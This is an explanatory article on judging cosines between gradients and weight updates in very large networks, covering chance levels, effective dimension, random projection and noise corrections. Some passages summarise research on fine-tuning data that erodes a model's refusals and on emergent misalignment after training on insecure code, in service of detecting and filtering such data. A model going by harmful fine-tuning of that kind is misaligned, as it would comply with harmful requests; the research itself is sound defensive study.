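# Comparing gradient and weight-update directions in very high-dimensional networks: chance levels, restrictions, projections and tests

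## What is compared, and why the angle is used

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these gradually to improve the network's performance on some measure. The parameters, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a single point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter, and training moves that point. To find out whether two pieces of training move a network in the same direction, researchers usually measure the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Leading language models have more than a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, and the open models whose internals researchers usually study have several billion. Some intuitions about angles from two and three dimensions fail badly in spaces this large.

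### Gradients, updates and the cosine

Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on some data and low when it does well. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its partial derivatives, one for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The gradient therefore points in a direction of increasing loss, so a plain training step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, from the parameters.

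Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, both equal to 1. Task A has the loss 1.5x² + 2y² and task B has the loss 2x² + 1.5y², so their gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3). The inner product of the gradients, the sum of the products of matching entries, is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. Each gradient has length 5. The cosine is the inner product divided by both lengths, 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. A third task with gradient (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0 with A, a right angle, and one with gradient (−3, −4) would have a cosine of −1 with A. Doubling any of these vectors doubles its length but doesn't change any of the cosines.

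A gradient is specific to one point in parameter space, so the angle between the gradients of the same two losses can change from point to point. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single parameter θ and the losses (θ − 10)² and θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so the cosine between their gradients is 1. At θ = 5, the first loss falls and the second rises, so the cosine is −1.

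The other kind of direction is the weight update, the network's parameters after some training minus those before it. An update may cover one step or a whole fine-tuning run, which trains an already trained model further on narrower data. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the update from fine-tuning on one task a task vector, and showed that one can edit models by doing arithmetic with these vectors. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, whose share of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8%, so the drop must have come from the update's direction rather than its size.

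The cosine between two weight updates depends on the starting point from which each is measured. *ACLArena* (2026) reports task vectors for a model trained on four domains in succession, each measured from the original base model. Every later vector therefore includes the earlier training, which can produce a large cosine even when the separate stages are at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, if a first stage moves the model by (1, 0) and a second moves it by (0, 1), the totals are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. In *ACLArena*, the cosine between the search domain and each of the two domains after it was about 0.57 when measured from the base model. Once the study isolated what each domain had added, no cosine exceeded 0.004 in size.

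Many updates in the literature come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each original weight matrix W and trained only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA they added to W. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the thinnest possible pair has 8,192 entries instead of nearly 17 million. Thinking Machines count about 3 million trainable numbers at that setting for a whole model of 8 billion parameters. An analyst can compute a cosine either on the entries of B and A or on the full change BA. Flipping the sign of every entry in both thin matrices leaves BA unchanged, so two identical changes to a model, with a cosine of 1 on BA, could have a cosine of −1 on the entries of B and A.

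### From an angle to a change in the model

Angles matter because of a piece of elementary calculus. Let M be any quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters, such as a loss, or the log-probability that a model assigns to a harmful answer. A small step u changes M by approximately the inner product of M's gradient with u:

change in M ≈ ∇M · u = (length of ∇M) × (length of u) × (cosine between them)

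In the example above, a training step on task A with learning rate 0.01 moves the network by (−0.03, −0.04). The relation predicts that the loss on task B will change by 4·(−0.03) + 3·(−0.04) = −0.24, and the true change is −0.2358. With a step ten times as long, the predicted change is −2.4 and the true change is −1.98. The error is 100 times larger because it grows with the square of the step length.

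Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this first-order relation to trace which training examples had improved a given prediction. They tested it on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual training steps for 100 test images. In plain gradient descent, each step follows the negative gradient, so a step on one example reduces the loss on another by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients. A positive product therefore means that the step reduces the loss on the other example, a point also made in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

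A positive cosine between a gradient and a weight update means that moving along the update would raise the loss. A plain gradient descent step on that loss goes against the gradient, so it would move the weights away from the update's direction.

The inner product depends on the two gradients' lengths as well as their cosine, and researchers often should not divide the lengths out. Two gradients of length 100 with a cosine of 0.01 have an inner product of 100, while two of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 have an inner product of 0.9. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) accordingly treats the inner product as the measure of practical interference between tasks, and uses the cosine for a separate analysis of direction. The reason to divide the lengths out is that they can reflect properties researchers did not mean to measure. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found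 that unnormalized gradients made their selection method favour short texts, so they normalized them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applies the relation to emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as code with security holes. M is the margin by which a 14-billion-parameter model prefers misaligned answers to aligned ones on unrelated prompts, and u is the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code. The optimizer was Adam, whose first step moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Because u has an entry of plus or minus 1 for every trainable parameter, its norm is extremely large. The inner products for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material differed by about 1.3 million. This number is hard to interpret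 by itself, and Nadaf compared the conditions by cosine, with values near 0.02.

Although the first-step inner products were small, they correlated across groups of prompts at 0.77 to 0.80 with the margin's later movement over as many as 375 training steps. Nadaf adds that most of this correlation reflects how easily the margin moves on a given prompt, whatever the training data, so it is weaker evidence about insecure code in particular than its size suggests.

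### What researchers ask of the angle

The oldest use of the angle between gradients is to find out whether two tasks interfere. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative, and removes the component of each that opposes the other. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), which looks for datasets that are better trained apart, calls such cosines "a standard tool". But there is reason to doubt how much they predict. *Gradient Surgery* reported substantially better learning after the correction, while *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs throughout training and found that their presence did not correlate well with final performance. The first-order relation between the cosine and the change in loss covers only one short step, and training takes thousands of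 steps, each from a new point with new gradients. Du and colleagues had already warned that a negative cosine at one point in training does not guarantee slower learning overall.

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions sometimes weakens a model's refusals. He and colleagues looked for the examples responsible by comparing their gradients with those of a few openly harmful examples. Similarity to harmful data alone ranked the examples badly. A Llama 2 chat model complied with 46.6% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the 100 most similar examples from one dataset, and with 53.1% after fine-tuning on the 100 least similar. They then subtracted each example's similarity to a safe reference, which paired the same harmful requests with refusals. With this score, compliance was 66.5% for the top 100 and 3.8% for the bottom 100, compared with 13% for a random selection. They suspected that confounding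 factors had affected the first score. A plausible candidate is whatever the gradients of all question-and-answer pairs have in common, which the subtraction would remove. *DataShield* (2026), a later filtering method, describes this two-reference design among the existing defences against such data.

Other researchers ask whether fine-tuning undoes safety training. For this question, the natural comparison is between the gradients of the fine-tuning data and the change that safety training made to the model's weights, as in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

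The same geometry can also show whether two models share an origin, which helps in enforcing licences and tracing where a model came from. Here the vectors are the weights themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the hidden units inside a network have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, gives a network that computes exactly the same function and that training was just as likely to have produced. If two models are unrelated, their similarity should look no different after one is shuffled. If one descends from the other, their units line up, and shuffling removes the match. Among 21 models with the same architecture, tests built on this idea identified all 69 related pairs.

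### Four choices and a puzzle

Behind any reported cosine are four choices, whether or not the analyst spells them out.

- **Coordinates:** the analyst decides which parameters enter the calculation, perhaps all of them, perhaps a single layer, perhaps a thinned sample like the one gradient entry in five that *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* keeps.
- **Subspace:** the analyst may project both vectors, keeping only the part of each that lies within a chosen set of directions.
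- **Baseline:** the value needs something to stand against, and zero may not be enough, since in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) the gradients of two different tasks had a mean cosine of −0.0001 while successive batches of the same task averaged only 0.04 for one task and 0.006 for the other.
- **Test:** the analyst needs a rule for deciding whether chance could account for the gap between the value and its baseline, and the shuffling of hidden units is one such rule.

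Chance levels, restrictions, projections and tests all bear on how to interpret a result from Bach and colleagues. They compared fine-tuning gradients with the direction from the safety-trained model back to the model before safety training. Over the full parameter space, which has about a billion dimensions, the cosine was about 0.006. That is an angle of 89.7 degrees, which would look like a right angle if drawn on paper. Two random directions in a space that large would almost always be far closer to 90 degrees. But a gradient is not a random direction, so this comparison alone does not settle whether 0.006 is negligible or large.

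## Theory: the angle between unrelated directions

Whether a cosine of 0.006 is large depends on how widely cosines vary between unrelated directions. The simplest model, the isotropic null, assumes that an unrelated direction is equally likely to point anywhere in parameter space. This assumption lets us calculate the spread of cosines exactly, but the actual spread for gradients can be several hundred times larger.

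### The isotropic null

Let a and b be vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with b isotropic. Rotation preserves angles, so we can rotate the space until a lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between a and b is then the first coordinate of b. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of b's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Only b has to be random, so this holds for any fixed a.

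Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, give the exact density of the cosine c:

f(c) = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d − 1)/2)) × (1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the factor containing it makes the total probability 1. The last factor gives the density its shape. On a globe, the places at one latitude form a circle, and the circles shrink towards the poles. In d dimensions, the points that have a given cosine c with a form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − c²), whose area is proportional to that radius to the power d − 2. Because the surface slants, the band covering a small range of cosines has a width proportional to 1/√(1 − c²). This lowers the power by one and gives (1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is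 equally likely. In a thousand dimensions the density at 0.1 is less than a hundredth of the density at 0.

When d is large, the curve is practically a normal distribution with variance 1/d. Huang and colleagues work with 768 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.036 and about 99.7% of random pairs fall within 0.108 of zero. For the sizes that matter in parameter space, the same arithmetic gives:

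| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range of 99.7% of chance cosines | The same range, as degrees from a right angle | 0.006 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.032 | ±0.095 | 5.4 | 0.19 |
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | ±0.003 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 10⁹ | 0.000032 | ±0.000095 | 0.0054 | 190 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.00001 | ±0.00003 | 0.0017 | 600 |

In a million dimensions, about two in a billion pairs of unrelated directions have a cosine of at least 0.006 in absolute value. In a billion dimensions, fewer than one in 10^7,800 do.

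Nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction one picks as the north pole. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. It happens because the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is a sum of d products, each about 1/d in size with a random sign. Most of these products cancel, so the sum is only about √d times the size of one product, or 1/√d. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces the result to the French mathematician Émile Borel. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) made precise what they call the folklore that high-dimensional random vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal.

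Two directions can be nearly orthogonal without being independent, even though independence implies a near-right angle under the isotropic null. For example, swapping neighbouring entries of any vector (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, …) and flipping one sign in each pair gives (−v₂, v₁, −v₄, v₃, …), which is exactly orthogonal to the original but completely determined by it. Noise can also push the angle between two measured gradients towards 90 degrees when the underlying gradients agree. A cosine far outside the chance range is therefore evidence against the null, but one inside it is very weak evidence that the two directions are unrelated.

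### Effective dimension

The isotropic null assumes that gradients vary equally in every direction. If some directions carry much more of the variation than others, two unrelated gradients will both have large components along those directions, with the same or opposite signs, and their cosine will be spread more widely.

The covariance matrix Σ of the gradients describes this unevenness. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the gradients along one of them. The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the eigenvalues. Suppose two gradients are independent, have mean zero and share the covariance Σ. Measured along the eigenvectors, their inner product is a sum of terms, each with mean 0 and variance λ², so the variance of the sum is tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The average squared length of each gradient is tr Σ. Dividing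 by both lengths gives

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √( tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² )

Setting this equal to 1/√D defines the effective dimension, D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²), which is the number of directions with equal variance that would produce the same spread. Many papers call it the participation ratio. It ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one line, to d, when the variation is isotropic (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026).

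A very small imbalance in variance can change whether a measured cosine is distinguishable from chance. Suppose a model has a billion parameters, one direction carries 1% of the gradients' variance, and the other 99% is spread evenly. The squared shares sum to 0.01² from the one direction plus about 0.000000001 from the rest, so the effective dimension D is about 10,000. The standard deviation of a chance cosine rises from 0.000032 to 0.01. The cosine of 0.006 that Bach and colleagues measured is 190 standard deviations from zero if all billion dimensions count equally, but 0.6 if the effective dimension is 10,000.

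The effective dimension determines the spread of chance cosines but not the shape of their distribution. With 10,000 equal directions, the distribution is close to normal, and about 55% of unrelated pairs have a cosine above 0.006 in absolute value. In the example with one dominant direction, only about 36% do, because the cosine is mostly a product of two random numbers, whose distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails. When a few directions dominate, unrelated pairs therefore exceed a threshold of three standard deviations more often than a normal distribution predicts.

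Measurements on language models point to concentrated gradients. *SALT* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, found that the gradients of individual responses occupy few dimensions and supply far fewer independent signals than there are responses. The degree of concentration varies, however. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), which follows speech models through fine-tuning, gradient energy was spread fairly evenly from the first steps in some runs but stayed in a few components for long periods in others. An effective dimension measured for one model, learning rate or stage of training may not hold for another.

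The participation ratio can't exceed the number of sampled gradients, which is five in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*. A value near 1 shows that the five gradients are nearly parallel or antiparallel, or that one is far larger than the rest, but a value near 5 is equally compatible with an effective dimension of a thousand or a billion.

One can avoid this ceiling by estimating the dimension from cosines. The mean squared cosine between isotropic directions is 1/d, which *ABID* (2020) uses to estimate d. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) notes that for centred but anisotropic vectors, the inverse of the cosines' variance gives an effective dimensionality. The main difficulty is finding gradients that are unrelated. A hundred mutually unrelated gradients form 4,950 pairs, which is enough to estimate the variance to within a few percent if the cosines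 are roughly normal, however large the effective dimension is.

### A shared mean

So far the gradients had mean zero. If they all contain a common component μ, their cosines no longer centre on zero. The expected inner product of two otherwise unrelated gradients is then the squared length of μ, and the typical cosine is

|μ|² / (|μ|² + tr Σ)

which is the share of the average squared length that belongs to the common part. A component with 10% of the squared length lifts the cosines to about 0.1. To lift them to 0.006, the common part needs only 0.6% of the squared length, and it could come from something as uninteresting as a shared text format.

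Embeddings, the vectors in which language models store words, show the effect clearly. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) computed the cosines between input embeddings within each of 13 models. The mean cosine ranged from 0.02 to 0.53, and was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. In all 13 models the spread was also wider than 1/√d, the value under the isotropic null. For GPT-2 it was 0.054, compared with 0.036 under the null. These numbers do not carry over to gradients, but gradients could equally well have a positive mean cosine or a wider spread.

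Subtracting the mean before computing the cosine removes the shift. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used these centred cosines to compare batches of training data with those selected by a method that uses gradients from throughout the model. The centred cosine was about zero for random batches and 0.29 for batches selected using only the gradients of the output layer. Because centring put the random batches near zero, the 0.29 is much easier to interpret. However, centring can also remove useful information, since a component common to all the gradients may be what a researcher wants to compare with a safety update.

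### Why a random probe misses the problem

The cosine between the gradient and an isotropic random vector has standard deviation 1/√d. Generating a few thousand such vectors and comparing their cosines with the observed one therefore only re-estimates this known value.

The reason is clearest when the two vectors have different covariances, Σ₁ and Σ₂. The variance of their cosine is then approximately

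tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂)

For an isotropic probe, Σ₂ is the identity matrix, which has trace d. The numerator becomes tr Σ₁, which cancels with the same term in the denominator and leaves 1/d, so the result does not depend on the gradient's spectrum. This is the earlier observation that only one of the two vectors has to be random. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on protecting private data with noise, proves the same density for a random direction against any fixed vector.

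As an extreme case, suppose that every gradient of a billion-parameter model lay along a single axis. Two unrelated gradients would always have a cosine of 1 or −1. Random probes would still produce cosines of about 0.00003, so a researcher who used them to set the chance level would report a highly significant match between any two unrelated gradients.

The same formula applies when one vector is a gradient and the other a weight update, as in the comparison by Bach and colleagues, but the two may have different covariances. Chance cosines are large if their high-variance directions coincide, and can be smaller than 1/√d if one kind of vector varies mostly in directions where the other does not. The effective dimension of the gradients alone therefore does not determine the chance level for a gradient and an update, and the comparison vectors should be produced in a similar way to the update.

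Huang and colleagues use their isotropic threshold only descriptively, because real embeddings are not isotropic. They add a second null by randomly flipping the signs of the observed differences.

### Subspaces and best matches

Researchers often compare whole subspaces, for example the span of several task vectors with the span of several others. The usual measure is subspace overlap, the average squared cosine of the principal angles between them, which is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when the larger contains the smaller. Each squared coordinate of a random unit vector in d dimensions averages 1/d, so the part of the vector inside an m-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of m/d. Averaging over the directions of a random k-dimensional subspace, with k no larger than m, gives the same value, so the overlap expected by chance is m/d, or max(k, m)/d in general.

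For subspaces of 10 and 100 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions and 0.0000001 in a space of a billion. An observed overlap of 0.1 would therefore equal the chance level in the smaller space and be a million times the chance level in the larger. Without the squaring, 0.1 becomes 0.32, which looks like a substantial relationship to anyone expecting zero.

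A random vector can be nearly orthogonal to each of the axes that span a large subspace and still make a much smaller angle with the subspace itself. In 1,000 dimensions, a random vector is usually within about five degrees of a right angle to each of 500 given axes. Its angle with the subspace they span is close to 45 degrees, because its small components along those axes together make up about half of its squared length.

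Choosing the best match from a list raises the chance level too. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. Each piece is the outer product of two vectors, u and v, which is a matrix containing every product of an entry of u with an entry of v. To see whether two runs with different random seeds found the same pieces, they took the most similar partner for each piece and averaged the cosines. Before training, the best matches averaged 0.126 for the u vectors and 0.012 for the complete pieces. After training, they averaged 0.48 and 0.28. The u vectors had the higher final score, but training raised their score about fourfold, compared with 23-fold for the complete pieces.

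Both baselines make sense. In 768 dimensions a typical chance cosine is 0.036, but the best match among 1,000 isotropic candidates has an average cosine of about 0.12. The baseline for whole pieces is lower because the cosine between two outer products is the cosine between their u vectors multiplied by the cosine between their v vectors, and multiplying two small cosines gives a smaller number than either.

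### Gram matrices

Some similarity measures have a chance level far from zero even when the entries are random and no one picks a best match. Bushnaq and colleagues examined whether different attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, read from the same directions. For each head with weight matrix W, they computed the Gram matrix M = WᵀW, whose entries are the inner products of pairs of columns of W. They measured the similarity of two heads as the cosine between their Gram matrices, treating each matrix as one long vector.

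In their model, W has h = 128 rows, the size of a head, and m = 768 columns, the width of the model. Fill W with independent standard normal numbers. Each of the 768 diagonal entries of M is a sum of 128 squares, so it is always positive and averages 128. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of 128 products with random signs, so it averages zero, with a variance of 128. Then:

- The inner product of two independent Gram matrices is about 768 × 128², since the off-diagonal entries cancel on average and the diagonals do not.
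- The squared length of one Gram matrix is about 768 × 128 × (128 + 768 + 1), and most of this comes from the off-diagonal entries.
- The expected cosine is the ratio, 128/897 = 0.1427.

In general the chance level is h/(h + m + 1), and the dimensions in the paper fit this formula. A simulation with 1,000 pairs of random matrices also gave 0.1427. The isotropic null would be badly misleading here, because it would place 0.1427 at 110 standard deviations above chance. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, and the cosine between isotropic vectors of that length has a standard deviation of only 0.0013. Gram matrices have a higher chance level because their directions are restricted. They all have a positive diagonal, which acts as a shared mean.

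The number is close to 128/768 = 0.167, the chance overlap of two 128-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions. It is a little lower because a random W weights its 128 directions unequally. The heads' combined matrices in the study, however, are each the product of a reading projection and a writing projection. For a product of two independent random projections, a similar estimate gives about 0.125.

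A model uses some of the 768 directions more than others, so Bushnaq and colleagues also computed a version weighted by the data. They scaled each direction by how much the model's internal activations vary along it before forming the Gram matrices. Unrelated heads can then look more alike, because the weighting emphasises the same few directions in both. They give no formula for the chance level and estimate it by simulation, applying the same weighting to random matrices. Repeating the approximation above with unequal variances gives a rough estimate of h/(h + D + 1), where D, the effective dimension of the activations, replaces m. If D were 100, the chance level would be about 0.56.

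### Random projection

The chance levels above assume full vectors, which are often impractical to store. *LESS* (2024) chooses fine-tuning data by comparing each candidate example's gradient with the gradients of a few examples of the target task. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the score as the cosine between the target gradient and the update that the optimizer Adam would make on the candidate, averaged over several checkpoints from a short training run. For a model with 7 billion parameters, LoRA reduces each gradient to less than 2% of the model's size, but that can still be more than a hundred million numbers for each of perhaps 200,000 examples.

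*LESS* therefore compresses each gradient to k = 8,192 numbers by random projection. It multiplies the gradient by a random matrix with k rows, so each new number is a randomly weighted sum of all the old ones. The full matrix would be too big to store. *Select or Project?* (2026), which compares ways of shortening gradients, describes a common solution in which each weight matrix of the model gets its own random matrix and a share of the k numbers proportional to that weight matrix's size.

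Each coordinate of a random projection gives a noisy estimate of the inner product between two gradients, and averaging k of them reduces the noise by a factor of √k. *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) derives the result for the cosine. If the true value is ρ, the projected value is approximately normal around ρ, with a standard deviation of (1 − ρ²)/√k. With k = 8,192, the standard deviation is about 0.002 for near-duplicates with ρ = 0.9. It is largest for vectors near a right angle, at about 1/√k, or 0.011. In effect, the chance level after projection is that of a k-dimensional space.

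A projection error of 0.011 is nearly twice as large as a true cosine of 0.006, so the estimated cosine would fall between −0.016 and 0.028 in 95% of projections and have the wrong sign in about three out of ten. Placing it three standard deviations above zero would take 250,000 projected dimensions. Repeating the calculation with the same random matrix reproduces the same error, but averaging over new matrices would reduce it. The variance of the projection error adds to the variance of the cosine between unrelated gradients, so with an effective dimension of 10,000 and a projection to 8,192 dimensions, the chance spread is about 0.015.

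Data selection can tolerate such errors because it needs only a good ranking. *Spokes* (2026), a method for choosing varied pretraining data, projected the gradients of 200,000 documents, where each gradient had 200 million entries. When it used only 1,024 dimensions and kept half of the documents, 95.5% of the documents it selected were also in the reference selection, compared with the 50% expected for two random halves.

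In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), by contrast, projection nearly destroyed the ranking. Of the 10% of gradients most similar to a given one, only about 13% were still in the top 10% after projection, when chance alone would give 10%. Such a result is expected if most of the true cosines differ by less than 1/√k. But randomly dropping part of each gradient before projecting improved the ranking, which the formula does not explain. The authors suspect that projection amplified numerical noise in the gradients.

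*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that selecting data with full gradients led to a benchmark score of 45.1, surprisingly lower than with random projection at every size tested. The paper suggests that projection suppresses high-dimensional noise while keeping the dominant structure. This is hard to reconcile with the projection matrix having random entries, which affect signal and noise alike. A better score after training is also not evidence that the projected cosines were more accurate.

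The number of dimensions needed also depends on what the analyst computes after projecting. The standard justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a number of dimensions proportional to log(n)/ε² will preserve the distances among n vectors to within a relative error of ε. This number doesn't depend on the original dimension, but halving the error quadruples it. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee is not enough for influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a prediction. Influence functions replace the plain inner product with g′ᵀF⁻¹g, where F is a matrix describing the curvature of the loss. Inverting F magnifies errors in directions where the curvature is slight.

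Hu and colleagues prove that if F is inverted without any correction, the projection needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of F, which in a large network is typically close to the number of training examples. Adding a constant λ to every eigenvalue of F before inverting it relaxes this requirement. The number of dimensions needed then depends on the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) over the eigenvalues λᵢ of F, which roughly counts the directions whose curvature exceeds λ. They call this sum an effective dimension too, but it is a different quantity from (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²). In tests on small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples, 10 to 100 times as many dimensions as this sum were sufficient.

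## Theory: why related directions can have a small cosine

Unrelated vectors look orthogonal in a billion dimensions, but adding dimensions does not by itself push the cosine between related vectors towards zero. If two vectors are related, a small cosine like the 0.006 of Bach and colleagues therefore needs another explanation, although people sometimes dismiss such values as an effect of high dimension.

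Du and colleagues, who use the cosine to decide when a second loss helps a network learn, answered this objection with two simulations. In the first, the cosine between two independent random vectors fell quickly towards zero as the number of dimensions grew. In the second, they added separate noise to two copies of one random vector, to imitate noisy measurements of a true gradient that two tasks share. The cosine between the noisy copies was larger in higher dimensions.

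If the noise is as strong as the signal, the average cosine between two noisy copies of the same vector rises from 1/3 in one dimension towards 1/2 as dimensions are added, and the spread around the average shrinks. In a million dimensions, nearly all pairs of copies have a cosine within 0.0025 of 0.5, while nearly all unrelated pairs are within 0.003 of zero. Related and unrelated vectors are therefore easier to tell apart in high dimensions.

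The noise cancels in the inner product, but it also makes both vectors longer, so the copies have a cosine of only 0.5 instead of 1. Du and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the noise doesn't affect the cosine.

Related updates can also have a cosine well below 1 in real networks. *PRISM* (2026) further trained each of two language models on two different data mixes. The cosine between the resulting weight updates was 0.52 for one model and 0.62 for the other. Measured against zero, these values are evidence of strong agreement, though *PRISM* takes them as evidence that the mixes steer the weights in substantially different directions. To find out how much of the gap below 1 comes from the data, one would need the cosine between two runs on the same mix.

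### Sampling noise

Researchers usually estimate a gradient from a batch of examples. The batch gradient is the true mean gradient μ plus an error. Let σ² be the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all parameters. Averaging over B examples reduces this to σ²/B. By the formula for a shared mean, the gradients of two independent batches have an expected cosine of about

|μ|² / (|μ|² + σ²/B)

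In the previous section μ was a nuisance, but here it is what a researcher wants to measure.

Suppose two tasks have exactly the same true gradient, and gradients from single examples have a cosine of 0.006. Larger batches would give:

| Examples per batch | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

The true cosine is 1 in every row.

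If the true gradients have a cosine ρ below 1, the observed cosine is about ρ × √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two gradients, calculated with the formula for each task. A vector with no noise has a reliability of 1. While noise dominates, the cosine between two batch gradients grows in proportion to the batch size B, and the cosine between a batch gradient and a fixed direction grows in proportion to √B. Two papers with different batch sizes can therefore report very different cosines for the same pair of tasks.

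Weight updates can be less noisy than single gradients because they add up many batches. If the mean gradient stayed the same for T plain gradient steps, its contribution would grow in proportion to T and the noise only in proportion to √T. The update would then be as reliable as one gradient computed on T times as many examples. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses this difference in growth to explain why fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour quickly but degrades the underlying representations slowly. It attributes the suppression to the mean of the updates and the degradation to their accumulated noise.

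The mean gradient does change during training, though, and successive steps can undo each other, so a longer run does not guarantee a more reliable update. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) measured this cancellation in one layer during pretraining. Over 1,000 steps, the weights moved 0.51 to 0.67 times as far as independent steps of the same size would have carried them. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps late in training, the ratio was only 0.30.

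### The ceiling and the correction for noise

The ceiling, √(r₁r₂), is the cosine expected if the true directions were identical. Researchers can estimate it from split-half reliability, which psychologists developed for tests. They divide a task's examples into two random halves, compute a gradient from each half at the same parameters, and take the cosine between the two gradients. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate less variable.

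Dividing an observed cosine by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true cosine. Suppose the two halves of task A have a cosine of 0.2, the two halves of task B have a cosine of 0.05, and a half of A has a cosine of 0.03 with a half of B. The ceiling is √(0.2 × 0.05) = 0.1, so the corrected cosine is 0.3. If the comparison between tasks uses all the examples, the reliabilities must also be for the full sets. A half-set reliability of r corresponds to a full-set reliability of 2r/(1 + r).

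The correction can also show that noise doesn't explain a small cosine. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, the within-task cosines of 0.04 and 0.006 imply a ceiling of about 0.015 for the cosine between tasks. A cosine of 0.01 would have looked like a right angle, even though it is about two thirds of that ceiling. The observed cosine was −0.0001, and its magnitude is less than 1% of the ceiling. Unless the estimate of 0.006 is badly off, sampling noise can't be hiding much agreement between the tasks.

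The correction is unsafe when the reliabilities are close to zero. Small errors in estimating them can then greatly change the result, which can exceed 1, or be undefined if one estimate is negative. The division also magnifies the error of the observed cosine. With a ceiling of 0.015, an error of 0.001 in the observed cosine becomes an error of about 0.07 in the corrected one. A cosine that was indistinguishable from zero before the correction is still indistinguishable from zero after it.

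The correction also assumes that the errors are independent. Near-duplicate examples in both halves of a task make the gradient look more reliable than it is, so the corrected cosine is too small. Examples that appear in both tasks raise the observed cosine, which makes the corrected cosine too large. Even an accurate reliability estimate includes everything the two halves share, such as text format, so the corrected cosine may reflect the format as much as the task.

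Splitting the data is a poor way to repeat the measurement of a weight update, because a model trained on half the examples may reach a different solution. It is better to fine-tune the same base model a second time on all the data, with a new random seed. The cosine between the two updates can then be used as a ceiling for task vectors.

### Irrelevant movement

Two vectors can also have a small cosine when they agree on the relevant part but most of their length lies elsewhere. Suppose the relevant parts have a cosine of ρ and make up shares s₁ and s₂ of the vectors' squared lengths. If the remaining parts are unrelated, the overall cosine is ρ × √(s₁s₂). For example, if the relevant part makes up 1% of each squared length and has a cosine of 0.6, the overall cosine is 0.006. Restricting the comparison to the relevant coordinates would recover the 0.6, but this requires knowing which coordinates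 are relevant.

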